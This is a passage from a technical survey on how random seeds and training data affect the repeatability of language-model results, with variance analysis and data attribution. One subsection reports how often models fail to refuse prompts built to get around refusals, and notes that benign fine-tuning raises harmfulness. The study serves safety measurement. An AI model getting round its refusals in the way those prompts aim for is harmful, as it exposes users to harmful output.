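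Language models are trained in stages, and a study that repeats only the last stage leaves out any variation from the earlier ones. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, and many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

### Pre-training with several seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the main public resource, a set of 50 runs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) later released 20 runs of a larger model. The table lists these and other sets of repeated runs.

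| Set of runs | Model size (weights) | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base | 25 |
| GPT-2 models | 124M and 355M | 10 in all |
| Llama-2 models (not public) | 7B | 10 |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M | 10 per size |
| DataDecide | 1B | 3 on each of 25 datasets |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1B | 10 varying the starting weights, 10 varying the data order |

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five PolyPythias seeds per model size to track how much the models' predictions differed during training. At each of 4,662 positions in held-out text, they computed the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities, then averaged over positions and pairs of seeds. They found that this average went through four phases during training.

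| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | All tokens about equally likely | Almost constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Overall word frequencies, with little regard to context | Falls quickly |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that depend on context | Rises quickly |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | The same, with better use of long contexts | Falls slowly, if at all |

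The models' predictions are most similar when the models have learned only how common each word is, because word frequencies are nearly the same for every seed. The predictions diverge once the models start using context. Loss keeps falling during this divergence, so the models get closer to the true distribution of text while getting further from each other. The divergence ends after about 1.4% of a full PolyPythias run, which has 143,000 steps.

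In the last phase, runs of larger models converge again faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models hardly converge at all and finish about as far apart as they were before training. Convergence also varies widely between words. Runs converge more on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they end up further apart than they started. An average over all tokens is weighted mostly toward common words, so it may miss the instability in names and technical terms.

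### Unstable answers and failed runs

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

On two science tests, $\kappa$ settled at about 0.5 after 10,000 steps. If a question has four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that models trained from two different seeds give the same answer about 62% of the time. Average accuracy was much steadier, and van der Wal and colleagues conclude that pre-training is largely stable.

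Two of the 50 runs, the 410M models with seeds 3 and 4, were clear exceptions. Their loss jumped during training, and they finished more than two standard deviations from the average accuracy for their size. Two failures in ten runs at this size are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6% to 51%. Seed 3 is also one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, which may make their 410M models look less alike than usual.

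Detecting a failing run early would let a developer stop it. In the two failed runs, statistics of the weights began to look unusual well before accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

Larger models still vary enough between runs to make comparisons unreliable. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that changing the random seed can shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Researchers often present gains of about 2% at this scale as improvements, even though the seed alone could account for them.

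Heineman and colleagues suggest estimating a benchmark's noise from a single run by measuring how much its score fluctuates over the last few saved checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation closely tracked the spread from new starting weights ($R^2=0.82$) and from new data orders ($R^2=0.86$). It can therefore identify noisy benchmarks, but it can't show which answers would change in another run, because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

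### A training method whose benefit depends on the seed

Some researchers train language models on an artificial language before training them on real text. In a typical artificial language, every opening bracket has a matching closing one, as in ( [ { } ] ). One study reported that this initial training let a 1B-parameter model reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens of real text, but the result came from a single run.

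Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the method with six European languages, four artificial languages and two tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). For their smallest models, this gives 48 combinations of languages and tokenizer, each run with three seeds. All three seeds gained in 20 combinations, all three lost in 6, and some gained while others lost in the remaining 22.

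If the method did nothing and each result were a coin toss, about 6 combinations would show three gains, 6 would show three losses and 36 would be mixed. The 20 consistent gains therefore suggest a real benefit in some settings, particularly English, which accounts for seven of them. But the combinations aren't independent, since several share the same baseline runs. In nearly half of the combinations, a researcher who trained once could have found either a gain or a loss.

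Larger-scale results are more favourable to the method. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested it on models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. One artificial language raised average benchmark scores by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training data. They repeated only one comparison, at 3B, with three seeds. Their other error bars show variation between checkpoints of one run, not between seeds. Their batches were 16 times larger than those of Riazhskykh and colleagues, which makes each gradient less noisy and may make the outcome depend less on the seed.

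### Fine-tuning scores and individual answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model similar to BERT, with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. They measured the spread in accuracy and the share of answers on which two models agree. The churn column below is 100% minus that agreement. The paper's "variance" is a standard deviation, according to its formula.

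| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 73.2% | 12.83 | 32.4% |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version (does one text imply another?) | 69.6% | 18.22 | 28.2% |

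On QQP, the scores are almost identical from run to run, but models from two runs still disagree on one answer in 25. Image classifiers show the same pattern. On RTE, the spread is so large that some runs probably failed outright. For example, three runs at 84% and two at 47% would give almost exactly the reported average and standard deviation.

Zhou and colleagues' results on QQP and BoolQ support their point that models' answers can vary across runs even when accuracy is stable, but their main example contains an error. On MRPC, a test of paraphrases, they report that models averaged 90.3% accuracy but two models were both correct on only 52.3% of examples. If models are wrong on an average of 9.7% of examples, two of them must both be correct on at least about 81%, so one of the reported figures must be wrong.

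A much larger model was also sensitive to its seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model to reason in Greek. The model uses only about 4 billion of its roughly 35 billion weights for each token. The researchers spent weeks comparing datasets and training recipes before they retrained one configuration with new seeds.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning (words) |
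|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any tested change to the data or recipe, and five conclusions were withdrawn because of it. In one of those tests, picking the 15,607 best-structured training examples raised the score by only 0.5 points over a random set of the same size. One recipe effect, of 6.9 points, still held because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

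Most of the range comes from a single bad run, which scored low mainly in logic. If the average weights its three subjects equally, the difference in logic scores accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace the large swings in logic to models that start answering "unknown" where the correct answer is "true". Other behaviour varied far less. All three models reasoned in Greek on essentially every question, and at similar length. This is strong evidence against trusting single-run accuracy differences in this set-up, but weak evidence about how much other large models vary.

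### Separating training noise from answer noise

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so their range comes from training, not from sampling answers. Many other studies sample their answers, so their spread across seeds includes noise from both training and sampling.

Training several models and drawing several answers from each makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose $S=4$ runs each answer the same question $K=10$ times and get 9, 7, 4 and 8 answers right. The observed success rates $\hat p_s$ are then 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8.

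1. Estimate the answer noise within each run and average it over runs:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p_s(1-\hat p_s)=0.194$$

2. Compute the ordinary variance of the four success rates, which is 0.047.
3. Subtract the answer noise left in an average of ten answers:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{run}}=0.047-\frac{0.194}{10}=0.027$$

In this example, the standard deviation due to training is the square root of 0.027, or about 0.16. Without subtracting the variance from answer noise, it would appear to be 0.22. Answer noise accounts for about 40% of the variance between the observed success rates.

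The estimate can be negative when the true training variance is small. Researchers should keep negative values when averaging over many questions, because replacing them with zero would push the average up. With four runs, the variance of the overall success rate is $0.027/4+0.194/40$, and collecting more answers from these runs would shrink only the second term.

Answer noise also affects scores on whole benchmarks. If a model answers each of 500 questions once and the answer variance averages 0.15, its score will have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15/500}$, or 1.7 percentage points, even if all training runs produce equally good models.

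*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when researchers compare two models on the same questions, the noise from sampling answers typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore makes such comparisons much more precise. Wang warns that greedy decoding or a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, can change the average score as well as the noise. A study of the model as people will use it should therefore sample at the normal temperature and estimate the two kinds of noise separately.

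### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes sampling from the model part of training. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training step makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Two runs with different seeds soon train on different texts because each learns from its own answers.

Recent studies nevertheless report fairly small spreads in final accuracy.

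| Study | Model and task | Seeds | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | 32B, programming | 3 for each of three settings | 0.5 or less |
| Same | 7B, programming | 3 for each of three settings | About 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *SD-Search* (2026) | 3B, answering questions with a search tool | 5 | 0.6 to 1.0 on large single-step tests |
| *PRIOR* (2026) | 7B, questions about images | 3 | 0.19 or 1.08, depending on the starting model |

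These figures mostly come from repeating reinforcement learning without repeating pre-training. The spread also depends on the test. In *SD-Search*, the standard deviation rose to 2.2–2.8 points on a test with only 125 questions, where luck has more effect. A supervised fine-tuning method (training on example answers) varied slightly less than the two reinforcement-learning methods, but five seeds per method are too few to establish a general difference.

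*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated every stage after pre-training with three seeds, for three models and five sequences of stages. It measured how often the models agreed with positions of the US Democratic Party. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally reduced the spread between seeds. DPO's effect on the spread after later reinforcement learning varied between models.

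A result can fail to reproduce for reasons other than the seed, such as a changed library or script. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on practical experience with reinforcement learning, recommends checking for those changes first.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Chang and colleagues studied how seeds affect safety using the DataDecide models, which include three 1B pre-training runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. For each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around refusals, they sampled 20 answers from each model and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

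To compare two models, they correlated these rates across prompts. Answer noise lowers such a correlation, so they estimated each model's reliability $\rho$ by comparing the rates from two halves of its answers, and corrected the observed correlation $r$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}$$

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
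| The same pre-training data, with different pre-training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model fails on depends much more on its pre-training run than on its dataset. The dataset matters more for the overall failure rate, where it accounted for 49% of the variance, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 19% for the safety-training seed, though the uncertainty around all three shares is wide. Comparing two datasets using one model each ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset.

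Chang and colleagues also repeated one pre-training run twice with its original seed. The three models had a correlation of only 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for models trained with different seeds on that dataset. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. These results agree with the one-bit experiments on smaller networks.

The models had at most a billion weights and came from one family, so larger ones may behave differently. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but hand labels on four models showed a similar gap between shared and separate runs. How much pre-training matters may also depend on the task. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement than changing the pre-training seed.

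Fine-tuning can still change safety noticeably. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model with five seeds on ordinary, harmless data. Harmfulness rose in every case, so the direction of the effect is well supported. Its exact size is uncertain, since the score in the most extreme case ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Part of that range may be answer noise, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7.

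Some newer safety benchmarks don't measure this variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which tests how fine-tuning can cause unwanted behaviour, trained each configuration with one seed and acknowledges that its confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds.

### What three to five seeds permit

Small studies can show that a conclusion fails when someone changes the seed. One contrary run was enough to undermine the comparisons of Greek datasets. They can also support an effect that is much larger than the spread, such as the change from English to Greek reasoning. They are poor at measuring the spread itself. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is:

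| Seeds | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 times the estimate | 6.3 times the estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 times | 2.9 times |

For the Greek model, whose estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, the interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7.

Comparing two spreads is harder still. *PRIOR* ran reinforcement learning three times from each of two starting models, fine-tuned on different data, and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. This difference does not establish that the choice of data can make training more repeatable. The second variance is 32 times the first, but with three runs in each group, the ratio has to exceed 39 to be significant at the 5% level.

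Repeating a small experiment on many datasets can make up for having few seeds on each. DataDecide has three runs on each of 25 datasets, which gives $25\times(3-1)=50$ degrees of freedom for estimating the average variance, the same as 51 runs on one dataset. If researchers removed data from all 25 datasets by the same rule and trained three more models on each, they could detect an average fall in variance of about 43% or more at two standard errors. This assumes that scores are roughly normal and that the proportional effect is similar on each dataset. The experiment would take 150 pre-training runs in total, and would test whether the rule reduces variance on average, but not whether it does so on any particular dataset.

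## When removing training data can narrow the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask which examples a developer should remove to change a measurement's variance across retraining runs. A developer who wants repeatable predictions needs to reduce that variance, but removing examples may not do so. In the simplest model of a network that fits its data exactly, no removal reduces the variance.

### A model in which removal never helps

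A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results, so its prediction for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$. Suppose it has more weights than training examples. Each run draws every starting weight independently with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then trains by gradient descent on the squared error until the loss is zero. The spread at a query $q$ follows in four steps.

1. The gradient of an example's loss is always a multiple of that example's input. Training therefore moves the weights only within the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all sums of multiples of them.
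2. Split the query into $q_\parallel$, the part inside the span, and $q_\perp$, the part at right angles to it.
3. Zero loss fixes the prediction for every training input. Since $q_\parallel$ is a combination of those inputs, $w\cdot q_\parallel$ is the same in every run.
4. Training never changes $w\cdot q_\perp$, which keeps its random starting value.

The variance across runs is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(w\cdot q)=s^2\,\lVert q_\perp\rVert^2$$

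Removing an example either shrinks the span or leaves it unchanged, so $q_\perp$ gets longer or stays the same. If the removed input is a duplicate or a linear combination of the others, the variance doesn't change. Otherwise, the input has a component orthogonal to the span of the others, and the variance rises by $s^2(u\cdot q)^2$, where $u$ is the unit vector in the direction of that component.

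For example, take a model with two weights that predicts $w_1+w_2$ for the query $q=(1,1)$, and a single training input $(1,0)$. Training sets $w_1$ equal to the label and leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, so the prediction's variance is $s^2$. Without the training input, both weights keep their random starting values and the variance is $2s^2$.

The label doesn't appear in the formula. A wrong label determines $w_1$ as completely as a right one, so deleting mislabelled examples may improve the average prediction but can't make the runs agree more. The order of the examples doesn't matter either, because each starting point leads to only one set of weights with zero loss.

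Some neural networks come close to this model. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) describes a "lazy" regime in which the weights stay so near their starting values that the output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights. In that regime, too, each example the network fits constrains its predictions, so removing one makes the predictions depend more on chance.

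Many linear models have almost no spread to reduce. Weight decay gradually erases the random part of the weights outside the span, and a large enough dataset leaves no such part. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of its accuracy was below 0.01 percentage points. Removing data can help only if training departs from the linear model above, for instance because no setting of the weights fits every example.

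### Examples that keep the weights moving

Consider a model with a single number $\theta$, trained on targets that contradict each other. The loss on a target $y$ is $(\theta-y)^2/2$, and each step uses one target, drawn at random, with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta(\theta_t-y_t)=(1-\eta)\,\theta_t+\eta\,y_t$$

The starting value soon stops mattering, because each step multiplies its contribution by $1-\eta$. But $\theta$ never settles, since every new target pulls it somewhere else. Once the variance $V$ has stopped changing from step to step, it must satisfy

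$$V=(1-\eta)^2V+\eta^2\operatorname{Var}(y),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{\eta\operatorname{Var}(y)}{2-\eta}$$

Suppose nine targets are 0, one is 10, and $\eta=0.1$. The targets have mean 1 and variance 9, which gives $V=0.9/1.9\approx0.47$. The effect of removing a target depends on which one is removed.

| Training targets | Average final $\theta$ | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0, one at 10 | 1 | 0.47 |
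| Nine at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight at 0, one at 10 | 1.11 | 0.52 |

Removing the outlier eliminates the spread, but removing an ordinary target widens it. With $N$ targets, removing one narrows the spread only if it is more than $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is roughly one standard deviation in a large dataset.

Removing the outlier also moves the average answer from 1 to 0. If the 10 was a typing error and the right answer is 0, the expected squared error falls from $1+0.47=1.47$ to zero. If the 10 was a genuine observation and the right answer is 1, the error rises from 0.47 to 1. In both cases every run gives the same answer after the removal, so a developer can't tell from the runs' agreement whether the removal was a good idea.

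In a large dataset, one example has little effect on the variance. Among 50,000 targets, removing one that lies ten standard deviations from the mean lowers the variance by only about 0.2%, which is far too small a change to detect with a few hundred runs. In practice, narrowing the spread would require removing a whole group of such examples.

A smaller step size also narrows the spread. With $\eta=0.01$, the variance for all ten targets falls to 0.045 and the mean stays at 1. Many training recipes reduce the learning rate to near zero by the end, which would leave little of this noise in the final weights. But in a neural network, noise early in training can still affect which solution a run reaches.

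### Examples that pull runs towards different solutions

A network can often fit its training data in several ways that give different answers on new inputs. If some examples favour one solution and others favour another, which one a run reaches may depend on chance. *Sometimes I am a Tree* shows this in small language models that learn to turn statements into questions.

Two rules fit every training question. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question. A model that has learned the main-clause rule therefore scores close to 100% on such sentences, while one that has learned the first-auxiliary rule scores close to 0%.

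The models also learned to copy 50,000 statements, and the mix of statements determined which rule the models tended to learn. Statements with a clause in the middle, like the unicorn sentence, led models towards the main-clause rule, while those with the extra clause at the end led them towards the first-verb rule. The researchers trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures. When one kind of statement dominated, most runs learned the same rule. With a mixture such as 90% to 10%, more runs kept fluctuating between the rules, and those that settled fell into two groups, near 100% and near 0%.

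Removing the minority statements from such a mixture could plausibly make runs agree. If this raised the share of runs that answer a question correctly from 50% to 95%, the variance of a right-or-wrong score would fall from 0.25 to about 0.05. But removing majority statements could turn a 95-to-5 split back to an even one, so a developer would need to know which solution each example favours.

The variety of the statements also matters. In another set of experiments, all the copied statements favoured the main-clause rule, and the researchers varied the number of distinct sentence structures among them.

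| Distinct structures | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the models memorize the structures and fail on new ones |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable training, with accuracy on the new questions rising and falling |
| 50 or more | Stable training, with the main-clause rule learned |

Cutting the number of structures in the training data from 50 to 10 would make training less stable. Cutting it to 3 would make training stable again, but the models would no longer handle unfamiliar sentences.

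These experiments show that the composition of a dataset can control how much runs differ, but they don't test removal. Each mixture contained the same number of statements, so examples of one kind replaced examples of another. The main measure of instability also tracks a single run over time. If half the runs settled firmly on one rule and half on the other, they would all count as stable, even though the spread across seeds would be as large as possible.

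*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports a similar concentration of variation near the limit of what a model can learn, using small generative models trained on data that follow an odd-or-even rule within groups of elements. With groups of four, every run learned the rule at about the same time. With groups of six and 4,096 examples, two of three runs of a diffusion model learned it, and the third increasingly memorized its training data. Even with 65,536 examples, only one of three runs learned the rule. Three runs per setting are too few to compare the spreads, but the results suggest that removing training data from a model at this limit might make its runs agree only because they all fail.

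### Datasets that a model can only just fit

The linear model at the start of this section has fixed inputs. In a neural network, random starting weights also affect the features, the internal quantities the network computes from each input. This can produce a large spread when the dataset is close in size to the largest one the network can fit exactly.

d'Ascoli and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training adjusts only the second layer, which has one weight for each of $P$ hidden units, using $N$ examples. With almost no regularization, the variance due to starting weights peaks sharply at $P=N$. In the limit of very large networks and datasets it becomes infinite there. Beyond that point it falls again, eventually in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units.

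With fewer units than examples, the network can't fit every example and averages over the conflicts between them. With equal numbers, exactly one setting of the second layer fits every example, and its weights are usually very large because they must reproduce label errors and details that the random features represent badly. A different first layer requires different large weights, so predictions for new inputs vary widely from run to run. With many more units than examples, training can find small weights that spread the errors over many features, where they largely cancel.

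A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the hidden units are linear, the training inputs and the query all have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, and every target is $+1$ or $-1$. The second layer starts at zero. Standard results on random matrices give the variance of the query's prediction over draws of the first layer:

$$\frac{N}{P-N-1}\ \text{ if } N<P-1,\qquad \frac{P}{N-P-1}\ \text{ if } N>P+1$$

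For $P=100$ hidden units:

| Training examples | Variance across runs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 150 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 |

Removing 40 examples from a set of 90 cuts the variance to a tenth. Removing 40 from a set of 150 makes the variance more than five times larger, because doing so brings the dataset closer to the peak. The choice of examples makes no difference here, since the formula includes only their number. If the variance drops after a scoring method selects examples for removal, the smaller dataset alone could therefore be the cause.

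*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) splits the variance of the same kind of network into parts due to starting weights, training inputs, label noise and their combinations. At the peak, each source's own contribution stays finite, but the terms that combine starting weights with data become infinite. Run-to-run variance on a fixed dataset includes those terms, just as the variance measured in the single-source experiments described earlier includes the interaction between starting weights and data order.

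Label noise makes the peak higher, but the peak also appears without it. Deleting every mislabelled example could therefore lower the variance near the peak without removing the peak.

Real networks can show the same pattern. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on a simplified two-class version of CIFAR-10, in settings close to the lazy regime. Test error peaked at about 30 units per layer. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights, the error was roughly flat beyond that width, as expected if the starting weights had caused much of the excess error. However, they used the full dataset at every step, and their theory leaves out the noise from random batches.

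A developer needs to know roughly where the peak lies to tell which side of it a model is on. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) places the peak, for squared error with $K$ outputs, at about $K$ weights per training example. For 50,000 images in ten classes, that is 500,000 weights. By this rule, a network with 400,000 weights reaches its peak at 40,000 images, so removing 10,000 of the 50,000 would put it at the peak. Duplicates don't count as additional examples, so removing them wouldn't change where the model is relative to the peak.

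Both this paper and d'Ascoli and colleagues find that suitable regularization smooths the peak away. Networks with far more weights than they need to fit their data are also well past the peak. The peak is therefore a good reason to expect removing data to help in some lightly regularized models of a particular size, but not in general.

### Disagreement about mislabelled examples

Mislabelled examples are natural candidates for removal because they conflict with correctly labelled ones and raise the peak. Separately trained networks also tend to disagree about them. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images mislabelled. The networks learned each correctly labelled image at about the same point in training, but learned each mislabelled image at different points. Agreement between them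 rose while they learned the correct labels, then fell as they began to memorize the wrong ones.

Shwartz and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, agreement between linear regression models trained from random starting weights falls at any point in training where overfitting is increasing in all of them. In their neural-network experiments, agreement also fell when test accuracy fell.

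The pattern also appears when only the seed differs. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Label Denoising through Cross-Model Agreement*, trained film recommenders to predict which films people had watched. They treated films viewers rated 4 or 5 as reliable signs of interest, and films rated 1 or 2 as noise. Two runs of the same model disagreed more about the noisy examples than about the reliable ones. The researchers found the same for images of handwritten digits after replacing 40% of the labels with random ones.

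These results show that models disagree on mislabelled examples, but those examples may not cause disagreement on other inputs. Deleting them removes them from the comparison whether or not predictions for other inputs become more repeatable. A difference in timing may also disappear by the end of training, because networks that have memorized every label agree on the whole training set.

Shwartz and colleagues filtered out suspect examples and trained new classifiers on the rest. They report better accuracy, but their comparisons don't measure the spread between retrained classifiers on fixed queries. If that spread did narrow, part of the reason might be that more accurate models tend to disagree less. Researchers would have to check whether removing data narrowed the spread more than expected from the gain in accuracy.

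### Barriers that persist on hard examples

Some correctly labelled examples are also hard to learn, and runs take longer to settle on them. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored each training image by how far networks' predictions were from its label early in training, averaged over ten runs. They then repeated Frankle and colleagues' experiment, in which two copies of a partly trained network finish training with different batches. They measured the barrier between the final networks separately on the 1,000 easiest images, the 1,000 hardest and a random set.

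On the easy images, the barrier was close to zero even when the copies separated early in training, while on the hard images it stayed high unless the copies separated much later. This fits the idea that hard examples keep runs apart, but all the networks had trained on the full dataset, so the result doesn't show that they would end up closer together without the hard images. A high barrier on an image shows that the average of two networks' weights handles that image badly, but not that the image pushed the networks apart.

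Hard examples are also the most useful ones for accuracy, up to a point. Paul and colleagues trained networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, choosing images from a band of difficulty scores and moving the band from easy to hard. Accuracy rose until the band included the very hardest images. At the hard end, the band with the highest accuracy left out only about 500 images, or 1% of the training set. When 10% of the labels were random, the best band left out more of the hardest images. A developer who removed many more of the hardest images to narrow the spread would probably lose accuracy, especially with clean labels.

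A follow-up paper, *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), gives somewhat more direct evidence that the choice of data affects barriers. Each network was trained on only the easiest images for the first few hundred steps, then copied, and the copies were trained separately on the full dataset. The barriers between the copies were smaller than after the same number of early steps on randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-100, 400 steps on easy images reduced the barriers about as much as 800 steps on all the data.

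However, the researchers left out the hard images only at the start of training, then added them back. The copies also shared their starting weights and early steps, so the comparison leaves out any differences that arise before they separate. Networks with low barriers between them can still give different predictions, as the earlier experiments with late randomness showed. Easy data also did not help in every kind of early training. When the researchers used it during learning-rate warm-up with large batches, the final networks were less accurate than those warmed up on random or hard images.

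### Removing 80% of the data

One of the two Jordan recipes mentioned earlier removed far more data. It dropped a fixed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, leaving 10,000, while the other recipe kept all the images but switched off augmentation. Their variances differed by a factor of 3.5.

| Recipe | Average accuracy | Accuracy of a large ensemble | Relative variance of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
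| 80% of images removed | About 87.5% | 89.8% | 1 |
| No augmentation | About 87.5% | 91.2% | 3.5 |

An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many runs, improved accuracy by about 3.7 points without augmentation but by only 2.3 points with the smaller dataset. Averaging helps most when runs make different mistakes, so predictions for individual images probably also varied more between runs without augmentation. Jordan concludes that augmentation reduces variance through a still unknown mechanism.

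The factor of 3.5 compares two weakened recipes with each other, so it doesn't show that removing data makes training more repeatable. Showing that would require comparing the reduced dataset with the full one under the same recipe. Removing the images more than doubled the error rate relative to the full dataset. As a rough guide, the error$/(2n)$ rule predicts that the variance of test accuracy would have about doubled too. Jordan also didn't choose the images for their effect on the spread, so we can't use the result to judge selective removal.

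Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, trained a very small language model, with 2.4 million adjustable weights, on random subsets of 128 to 131,072 text sequences from a collection of news articles. At the sizes they repeated with several seeds, results varied less as the subsets grew. This suggests that smaller datasets make results less repeatable, but changing the seed also changed which articles were in the subset. Small random samples differ from each other more than large ones do, so sampling variation alone could have produced the trend.

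## Scoring training examples by their effect on the spread

Removing an example can narrow or widen the spread, so a developer needs to score the candidates before deleting any. Retraining without each example in turn is impractical, since 50,000 training images at 50 runs each would require 2.5 million runs. Training data attribution methods estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. Most estimate how one model or the average over runs would change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead try to predict how the whole distribution over runs changes, and call this distributional training data attribution.

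### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Let $X$ be a measurement on one query from a random run on the full dataset, and $Y$ the same measurement from a random run trained without example $k$. The distributional influence of example $k$ is a number that compares the distributions of $X$ and $Y$. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three versions.

| Influence | Definition | What it measures |
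|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}(Y)-\mathbb{E}(X)$ | How far the average over runs moves |
| Variance | $\operatorname{Var}(Y)-\operatorname{Var}(X)$ | Whether the spread widens (positive) or narrows (negative) |
| Wasserstein | $W_2(X,Y)$ | How much the distribution changes in any way |

(The paper subtracts in the opposite order for the mean, which only reverses the sign.) The same definitions work for a group of examples. A developer who wants more repeatable predictions looks for negative variance influence, usually with mean influence near zero so that the average prediction stays about the same.

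### Estimating the change without retraining

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Train $R$ models on the full dataset with different seeds, and record each one's output $m_r$ for the query.
2. For each run, estimate the shift $s_r$, the amount by which its output would have changed if the example had been absent.
3. Add the two. The sums $m_r+s_r$ are the predicted outputs of $R$ runs without the example.
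4. Compare the two sets of outputs by their means, variances or Wasserstein distance.

Every candidate and every query uses the same $R$ models, so no retraining is needed after the initial set of runs. The second step is the difficult one.

The variance of a sum gives the predicted change in spread:

$$\operatorname{Var}(m+s)-\operatorname{Var}(m)=2\operatorname{Cov}(m,s)+\operatorname{Var}(s)$$

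If every run shifts by the same amount, both terms are zero and the spread doesn't change, however large the shift. $\operatorname{Var}(s)$ is never negative, so shifts that vary across runs but are unrelated to the outputs widen the spread. The removal narrows the spread only if it lowers the high outputs relative to the low ones by enough to outweigh $\operatorname{Var}(s)$.

Here is an invented example with four runs. The variances divide by 4, not 3, to keep the arithmetic simple.

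| Run | Output | Shift | Predicted output without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 5 |
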